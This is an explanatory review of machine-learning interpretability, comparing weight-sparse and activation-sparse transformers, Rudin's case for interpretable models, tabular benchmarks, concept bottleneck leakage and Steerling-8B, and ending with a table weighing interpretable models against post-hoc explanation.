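These results don't transfer directly to the OpenAI circuits, because Drori set the discarded nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues held them at their average values. Drori thinks using averages might have made the circuits more faithful, but the pronoun circuit would then have had about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues don't claim complete faithfulness, and say their circuits would fail a stricter test that swaps values the explanation treats as equivalent. The prediction about long lists held in the full model, so this criticism doesn't undermine it.

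Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. A commenter on the post proposes a harder test, in which an adversary chooses which discarded nodes to switch off to try to make the circuit fail. A circuit that passes can't depend on a convenient combination of deletions. The commenter suspects, without having checked, that recent work on circuits of ordinary neurons has the same weakness. If so, it might affect results like those of Arora and colleagues, whose small circuits in Llama are otherwise a reason to doubt that models need sparse training.

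### Can people read a single weight?

Examining weights individually is one way to avoid pruning. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, delete one weight at a time and record where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and writes up to 100 short Python functions, each a candidate rule for when the weight matters. For example, one weight in a story model mattered around words for speaking, such as "called" and "shouted".

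To test a rule, they delete the weight everywhere except where the rule applies, and calculate

recovery = 1 − (loss with the rule − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

They also keep the weight only where the rule does not apply and repeat the calculation, calling the result the inverse. Suppose deleting the weight entirely raises the loss by 0.010. If keeping it only where the rule applies leaves the loss 0.001 above normal, the recovery is 0.9. If keeping it only where the rule does not apply leaves the loss 0.009 above normal, the inverse is 0.1. A good rule has a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25, and applies to no more than half of the text.

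| Model | Weights that pass on the text used to find the rule | Weights that pass on new text | Weights that pass reliably on ten more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The most useful comparison is between the two story models, which have the same architecture and training text but differ in whether training forced weights to zero. The sparse model's weights passed the strictest test about six times as often as the other model's. This is good evidence that the number of connections affects readability when everything else, including the activation function, stays the same.

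Effect size may explain part of the gap. A dense model spreads its computation over many more weights, so deleting one changes very little, and a small effect is hard to describe reliably. The sparse models had more weights with large effects, and about a quarter of those passed. However, sparse models still did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with similar-sized effects.

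The results are still far from a readable model. In the best case, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, so a reader may know that a weight is important near the word "shouted" without knowing what it contributes there.

### Why sparse models are expensive

A network with a thousandth of the weights does not run a thousand times faster, because graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues report that an Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second this way, but only about 60 trillion with its other circuits, which can handle scattered weights and skip the zeros between them.

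Training also uses compute inefficiently. The program has to calculate an adjustment for every weight, including those at zero, to find out which zeros should become nonzero again. Many neurons also stop responding to any input, so the compute used on them is wasted. Gao and colleagues think better programs could help, but they think sparse models of this kind can never run as efficiently as dense ones. They don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way.

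The estimate of 100 to 1,000 times is disputed. A critic cited it as proof that useful amounts of sparsity cripple a model. One of the paper's authors replied that the figure was quite pessimistic, because the team had concentrated on getting the method to work at all and had hardly tried to make it efficient. Some improvement is possible, since Drori's version of the code trained about three times faster in tests. But even at the low end of the estimate, a threefold gain would leave a gap of more than thirtyfold, and the argument about hardware suggests that much of it will remain.

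The same author thinks a readable model that needed 100 times the compute would still be very valuable. Such a model would be about one GPT generation behind, and nobody has a readable version of even GPT-3. Another participant hoped people could learn from such a model how to build better ones with far less compute. The author doubted this, and expected ordinary engineering to reduce compute much more for the same effort.

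Size is a separate obstacle. Gao and colleagues couldn't keep their models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3 has. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, keeping larger models readable was still a challenge in November 2026.

### Using a sparse model to explain a dense one

Most people want to understand models that already exist, so Gao and colleagues tried training a sparse model as a readable partner for a dense one. At each layer, a pair of maps called a bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. A bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary entries also have to work as the activations of a second model.

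Training rewards accurate conversion in both directions. It also penalises any difference between the dense model's normal output and the output of hybrids, in which the calculation starts in one model, passes through a bridge and finishes in the other.

The researchers then used the sparse model to edit the dense one. They took a channel that recorded the type of quotation mark, worked out how much it would change if a double mark became a single one, and sent that change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. Editing a second channel, which distinguished lines ending in a colon from other lines, made the dense model more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker.

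These two hand-picked edits in four-layer models show that directions found through the bridge influence the dense model, not that the dense model uses the same circuit. Training compute also limits the method, because the sparse partner has to be about as capable as the model it explains. Gao and colleagues suggest training partners only for narrow subjects such as deception or refusals.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a second model. They replace a table of weights W with the product of two tables that are mostly zeros:

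W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. For example, a table that connects four inputs to four outputs with sixteen weights of 1 gives the same outputs as a single unit with eight connections, which adds the inputs and sends the total to every output.

They chose the two tables to reproduce the original outputs on a sample of text, using less than 1% of the data that rival methods needed for the same accuracy. At that accuracy, their circuits generally needed fewer connections than the rivals' to reproduce the model's behaviour on a task. They replaced one table at a time in models with up to 27 billion parameters. They also replaced all 48 attention and neuron tables in the smallest GPT-2, but had to retrain the nonzero values to stop errors from accumulating.

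This removes most of the downside, but people may still find a short list of connections hard to understand. The method also tests circuits by holding discarded units at their averages, so it needs checks like Drori's.

### Limiting how many neurons are active

Researchers can also limit the number of active neurons and leave the weights dense. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model with ReLU neurons on children's stories. For each token, only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer stay on, the ones with the largest outputs. They scored 100 neurons by how well an AI system's descriptions predicted when each would be active, a test on which guessing would be right half the time.

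| Model, all with ReLU | Neurons per layer | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, same text-prediction loss as the limited model | 1,024 | 60.5% |
| No limit, same width as the limited model | 8,192 | 66.7% |
| At most eight active neurons | 8,192 | 86.6% |

The activation function was ReLU in all three models, so it can't explain the difference. Width helped a little, but most of the gain came from the limit. The price was eight times as many neurons per layer for the same quality of prediction. Across 35 models, loss roughly followed

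loss = 1.696 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015

where M is the width of the layer in multiples of 256 neurons and K is the number allowed to be active. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the predicted loss by about 3%, which a layer 2.3 times as wide would offset. This is a much better bargain than a hundredfold increase in compute, but nobody knows whether it holds for models that have to learn more than children's stories.

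Korznikov and colleagues also used the model to test other interpretability tools, because they knew which neurons had produced each layer's output. A transcoder's entries matched the real neurons' output directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.47 for a sparse autoencoder. A readable model can therefore be useful even if nobody deploys it, because researchers can check a tool's results against known answers, which they don't have for ordinary models.

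### Are the designers guessing?

Some critics argue that a network picks up much of its structure from the world it is trained on. A designer who requires it to use decision trees, or few connections, is in their view guessing what that structure looks like. One critic compares this to drawing a map of New York without looking at the city. If the map is wrong, adjusting it won't help, and a failed design shows only that the guess was wrong, with little indication of what to try next. For example, random forests combine many decision trees, each readable in principle, but large forests turned out to be about as hard to understand as neural networks.

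One of the sparsity paper's authors replied that an assumption doesn't have to be exactly right to be useful. Sparse autoencoders make only the crude assumption that features are rarely active, yet their dictionary entries seem closer to real concepts than single neurons do. Requiring few connections as well is also crude, but it simplified some circuits that had needed a complicated set of dictionary entries.

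The reply is convincing against the strongest form of the objection. The long-list prediction in particular would be a strange coincidence if the sparse model had nothing to do with how models normally count brackets. But the evidence comes from small models and simple tasks, and Drori's nonsense circuit shows that a tidy result can come from the method. The critics' warning about poor feedback applies most clearly to that circuit, because a researcher who only tried to make circuits smaller would have counted it as a success.

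Another participant argued that a constraint should hurt performance only if it stops the network from learning the world's real structure, and that a correct constraint might even improve performance. Sparse models need a lot of compute, but much of that is due to the design of computer chips, which has no bearing on whether concepts in the world have few connections. So even on this view, the compute needed doesn't show that this guess about concepts is partly wrong.

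A researcher who had spent months making a model of bacterial DNA more readable reported that many of its neurons matched recognisable concepts. But the researcher had expected one neuron for each of two well-known DNA patterns, and instead found a group of neurons that each responded to a single position within the patterns. This is stronger evidence against designs in which people name the model's concepts in advance than against sparsity, which limits the number of connections and lets training determine the concepts.

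Forcing sparsity can make a model easier to read, but the commenter who wanted to replace neural networks altogether was right that it complicates the mathematics of training. Gao and colleagues needed a special schedule for the size of each adjustment, a limit on sudden changes and a slow approach to the final number of weights. They also left in a programming error because fixing it seemed to make the results slightly worse. Nobody is likely to prove elegant theorems about this procedure, but it produced one circuit that people could draw in full and another that let them correctly predict a mistake.

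## Is it better to build interpretable models or to explain opaque ones afterwards?

For tabular data, such as loan applications or medical records, people can often build a readable model that predicts nearly as well as most opaque ones. For images and text, the models presented as interpretable still contain a large opaque network, and only part of what they compute is readable. Much of the debate goes back to Rudin's argument against black boxes, which mostly concerned decisions based on tabular data.

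### Rudin's case against black boxes

For high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, Rudin advises people to use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. One reason is that explanations can misrepresent how the model works. Rudin also calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict.

The main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors into account. An algorithm called CORELS learned a much shorter model from records in Broward County, Florida:

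- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, these rules have similar true and false positive rates to COMPAS. They predict an arrest for a 22-year-old with two earlier offences but not for a 30-year-old with the same record, and anyone reading them can see that age made the difference. Readable rules can still be unfair, and many people would object to using sex or age this way, but a defendant's lawyer can see which parts of the rules to object to.

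CORELS chooses the list that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least 1% of the cases to be included. Problems like this are computationally hard in the worst case, but CORELS found the best possible list for these data in under a minute.

A long questionnaire is also more likely to contain errors. If clerks mistype 1% of the answers, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 answers will have at least one. COMPAS also doesn't account for how serious the current charge is, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this.

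Readability can even improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in accuracy on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the results, noticing errors in the data and correcting them.

Rudin suggests that accurate simple models should be common because many different models predict about equally well when data is limited. If this collection of models, which Rudin calls the Rashomon set, is large enough, it probably includes a readable one. Rudin presents this argument as a theory that still needs testing.

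### How far does the argument reach?

Rudin says the documentation for COMPAS suggests that people could interpret the model if the company published it, so it is a poor example of a model that is too complicated to understand. The comparison with COMPAS is good evidence that courts don't need a secret model, but weaker evidence that an interpretable model could replace a neural network.

Rearrest is also hard to predict from anyone's record, and when an outcome is hard to predict, many models should be about equally good. A clear photograph of a cat, by contrast, leaves very little doubt about the answer. On a task like that, a model that is slightly too simple will make errors that a better model avoids, so there is less reason to expect a readable model among the best ones.

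One objection to interpretable models is that a company can't easily charge for three rules that anyone can copy. Another is that they take more effort, since experts have to decide what "readable" means for each problem. Rudin accepts both points but thinks a flawed decision about someone's health or liberty matters more than an analyst's time. Others defend black boxes for finding patterns that people would miss. Rudin replies that a flexible enough interpretable model could find the same patterns. This is true if the pattern has a short description, but nobody can know in advance whether it does.

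Rudin also gives post-hoc methods some credit. One network for reading chest X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which described the equipment, not the patient's lungs. Rudin thinks even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The weaker version seems easier to defend because it makes organisations check whether a good interpretable model exists instead of assuming that one always does.

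### Accuracy on tables

The strongest readable competitors on tables are mostly additive models, which have the form

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₖ(xₖ)

People can plot each g as a curve and read off exactly how much a person's age or income added to a prediction. Microsoft Research's explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds these curves from many small decision trees.

An additive model can't compute exclusive-or. Its outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to g₁(0) + g₂(0) + g₁(1) + g₂(1), and so do its outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0). But exclusive-or needs the first pair to total 0 and the second to total 2. EBMs can compute it if they add terms for chosen pairs of inputs, and people can still plot those terms. Patterns that depend on many inputs at once remain a problem, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) says additive models lose accuracy on datasets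 where such patterns dominate.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best current comparison, a public leaderboard based on 51 datasets chosen by hand from 1,053 candidates. The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, as in chess, and a method rated 400 points above another should beat it about 91% of the time. It also shows the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than each other method's, averaged over the datasets. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains this measure in detail. The table shows results that *TabAbax* reported in November 2026. For every method except Kumo-Tabular, the results come from tuning the settings and combining several versions of the model.

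| Method | Type of model | Elo | How much lower the best error is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Pretrained neural network | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| RealMLP | Neural network trained on each dataset | 1,476 | 15.1% |
| XGBoost | Boosted decision trees | 1,359 | 17.8% |
| EBM | Additive model | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear | Linear or logistic regression | 988 | 33.8% |

These ratings imply that XGBoost would beat the EBM about 65% of the time and Kumo-Tabular would beat it about 98% of the time. The differences in error are smaller than these win rates suggest. On a dataset where each method performed at its average, the EBM's error would be about 4% higher than XGBoost's and 20% higher than Kumo-Tabular's. For example, if Kumo-Tabular had an AUC of 0.95, the EBM's would be 0.94.

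Rudin's claim therefore holds up fairly well against boosted trees, which were the usual choice for tabular data in 2018, but less well against the latest pretrained networks. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes EBMs as about as accurate as XGBoost and random forests, though on this leaderboard they are somewhat behind XGBoost and somewhat ahead of random forests.

The type of problem also matters. The EBM trailed XGBoost by only 63 points on the 38 datasets that required choosing a category, but by 294 points on the 13 that required predicting a number. The second figure is quite uncertain because it comes from so few datasets.

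Older comparisons were more favourable to additive models. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets. Neither type of model was consistently better, though neural networks tended to do better with more data and more inputs. But half the datasets with a reported size had 1,400 cases or fewer, and 70% of the networks with a reported depth had a single hidden layer. The results therefore apply more to the small networks that scientists have typically used than to the best networks available now.

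Choosing an interpretable model also takes some work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best at predicting numbers, but no method was consistently best at predicting categories. Methods that search for very compact models also took much longer to train. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model and measuring how much accuracy each more complex one adds. This is worth doing because the accuracy gap between simple and complex models on a particular dataset can be much larger or smaller than the average.

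### Predicting through named concepts

Additive models work on tables because each column already means something. A curve showing how the brightness of one pixel affects the prediction would tell people almost nothing, so an interpretable image model first has to find meaningful parts of the image.

Rudin's group built networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. A bird's head might resemble the head of a clay-colored sparrow, for example, and the network adds up such similarities to choose a species. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the networks they were built from. The similarities determine the answer, but a neural network calculates them, so people can see which parts it matched without necessarily knowing why it scored them as similar.

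In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network scores a picture on named concepts such as "striped" or "has hooves", and a second part uses only those scores to choose the picture's class. Training needs pictures that people have labelled with both the concepts and the correct class. A user can then read the scores, correct a wrong one and see how the model's answer changes.

The bottleneck can reduce accuracy because it discards anything the concepts don't cover. If "striped" is the only concept, for example, the second part can't distinguish a zebra from a tiger. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this loss of accuracy as a frequent trade-off.

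### Leakage

In practice, the second part may distinguish zebras from tigers anyway. Suppose the network gives zebras a "striped" score of 0.90 and tigers a score of 0.99. The concept looks perfectly accurate because both scores correctly indicate stripes, but the second part can answer "tiger" whenever the score is above 0.95. Researchers call this leakage because the score carries information that its name doesn't describe.

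Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. A user who sees a zebra with a stripes score of 0.90 might raise it to 1, since the animal has stripes, and the model would then predict "tiger". In a less artificial example, *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a score for "young" that encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict that a person is male.

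One way to measure leakage is to compare how much information the score and the true concept each carry about the label. With equal numbers of zebras and tigers, knowing that an animal has stripes gives 0 bits of information about its species, while the leaky score gives 1 bit.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove the difference between 0.90 and 0.99. But the network could still mark some tigers as unstriped, so that a wrong concept helps produce the right label. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), yes-or-no concepts leak less but still leak. Other designs represent each concept with a list of numbers. This can recover some accuracy, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that it tends to increase leakage.

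*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs by how much extra information their concept scores carried about the label, with zero meaning none.

| Design | Extra information about the label |
|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 |
| A list of numbers for each concept | 0.098 |
| Probabilistic concepts | 0.108 |
| Energy-based model | 0.002 |

The energy-based model's concepts leak almost nothing because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. The figures come from a single training run, but they show why a low leakage score isn't enough to establish that a model is interpretable.

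Many designs deliberately include such a bypass. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that removing it can greatly reduce accuracy. If the concept list is incomplete, the model has to carry the missing information some other way, and a disclosed separate channel is less misleading than concept scores that contain hidden information.

A newer design did better in its developers' tests. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested for leakage by retraining each model with the concept labels shuffled among the pictures, so that the labels no longer indicated what a picture showed. A model that still predicts the right answer must be getting information through its scores that the labels don't contain. The new design showed no sign of leakage, while a "label-free" model, which does without human concept labels, leaked strongly. The test used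 full sets of concept labels, which are rarely available for real problems.

### Language models with named concepts

The largest attempt to apply this idea to language is Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. Guide Labs says in its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), that the model can trace any token it generates back to its input, to concepts people understand and to its training data. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues explain more precisely what this means in the technical paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026).

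Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters and learned to fill in hidden words in a passage. Its bottleneck comes near the end, just before the weights that give every possible token a score. Madsen and colleagues first used an automatic system to draw up more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and to label over a trillion tokens of text with them. The model expresses its final activations as a sum of directions for these concepts plus a remainder. The score for a token y is therefore

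score(y) = sum of φ_c(y) over all concepts c + ρ(y)

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is the contribution of the remainder. In the code that Guide Labs published, the remainder consists of features without names and a small correction.

For example, "butter" might have a score of 5, with 2.5 from "baking", 1.5 from "dairy products" and 1 from the remainder. Deleting "baking" at the bottleneck would then lower the score by exactly 2.5.

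This guarantee holds, but it is narrow, because the last step of an ordinary transformer also multiplies its final activations by fixed weights and adds up the results. A researcher could split those activations into parts after training, keep the leftover error as one more part, and get sums that are just as exact. Steerling differs in that its training pushes the model to put as much as possible into concepts that already have names.

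The sums are also computed only after the main network has processed the text, so they can attribute a word to "baking" without explaining how the network recognised that the text was about baking. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that people can understand every neuron or attention head. They also acknowledge that leakage remains possible. If a concept called "sports" also carried information about gender, its contribution would still be correct, but its name wouldn't fully describe the information it carried.

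The other two kinds of tracing have limits too. To measure an input word's importance, the researchers replace it with a "hidden word" marker and see how the output changes. The model saw this marker throughout training, so the test avoids the unfamiliar inputs that make many post-hoc methods unreliable. To trace an output to training data, they look for passages that the model represents similarly, but they don't claim that those passages caused the output.

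A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. This is wrong about the final scores, because any concept with a nonzero contribution changes them by construction. But the main network could reach its decision in some other way and then use the concepts only to express it, which the exact sums can't rule out.

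Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling on 1.2 trillion tokens, then on another 150 billion with more code and mathematics. Its average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similarly sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Because Steerling also had less training, this comparison can't show how much the concepts lower its score.

They therefore trained smaller models with and without concepts, over a roughly 1,000-fold range of compute. The concepts caused a small loss in efficiency that didn't grow with scale, and the models' scores on the company's interpretability measures improved. In Steerling, the concept module makes up only 4% of the parameters. The weight-sparse transformers, by contrast, needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models. Much of the difference is probably due to how much of the model each method is meant to make readable,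 since Steerling leaves its main network dense.

Some designs put bottlenecks inside the network. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) replaces the large learned dictionary in each layer with a fixed formula that has no parameters, which saves a lot of memory. The paper describes the loss in performance as modest, but the model is only about the size of GPT-2.

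Rudin expects to find a readable model among the accurate ones because equally accurate models can differ inside. Madsen and colleagues use the same fact as a reason to distrust post-hoc explanations, which may describe only the model that one training run happened to produce. Steerling's list of concepts stays the same across runs, which makes explanations easier to compare, although each run could still attach slightly different information to the same concept name.

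### Do people make better decisions with a readable model?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. A linear model gave them a prediction for each apartment. The researchers varied whether the model used two features or eight, and whether people could see its weights. For almost all the apartments, everyone saw the same prediction, so differences in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

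In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its weights. Following the predictions more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than its users on typical apartments.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its predicted price was far too high. People who could see this weight corrected the error less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, found the same result.

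This disadvantage disappeared in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, with 800 people, but not among those who were warned that the apartment was unusual. The researchers suspect that the weights distracted people from the apartment. In the first two experiments, people who could see all eight weights did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating typical prices.

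These experiments compare seeing a model's weights with not seeing them. None of the participants received a post-hoc explanation, so the results don't show whether interpretable models help people more than post-hoc explanations do. The participants were also members of the public, not experts checking a model before anyone used it. The model's transparency did help the researchers, who noticed the large weight on bathrooms and designed the misleading apartments around it. A readable model may therefore be more useful to someone looking for its flaws in advance than to someone making a series of quick decisions.

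### Choosing between the approaches

For a new system that makes decisions from tabular data, it makes sense to try an interpretable model first, because developers can measure how much less accurate it is than an opaque one before choosing between them. For the most capable language models, researchers currently have to rely mainly on post-hoc methods, despite their weaknesses, because nobody has built a readable model that can do the same work. Developers can also combine the two approaches, for example by using a concept bottleneck to show which concepts affected an answer and post-hoc methods to investigate how the network below it detected them.

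| | Building an interpretable model | Explaining a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Exact for rule lists, additive models and the final step of a concept bottleneck, but leakage can make a concept's name misleading | Varies by method, so researchers have to test the explanations |
| Coverage | The whole model for a short rule list or a small additive model, but only the last step for a model like Steerling-8B | Potentially any part of the model, but usually one behaviour or layer at a time |
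| Cost | A new training run, and often concept labels or expert time; up to 1,000 times the compute for weight-sparse transformers | No retraining of the model, but sometimes a tool as large as the model and a lot of checking |
| Capability | Close to boosted trees on many tables; well behind the best models on language | Unchanged, because the original model stays in use |
| Use on existing models | Usually requires a new model or further training | Yes, although many methods need access to the model's weights or activations |
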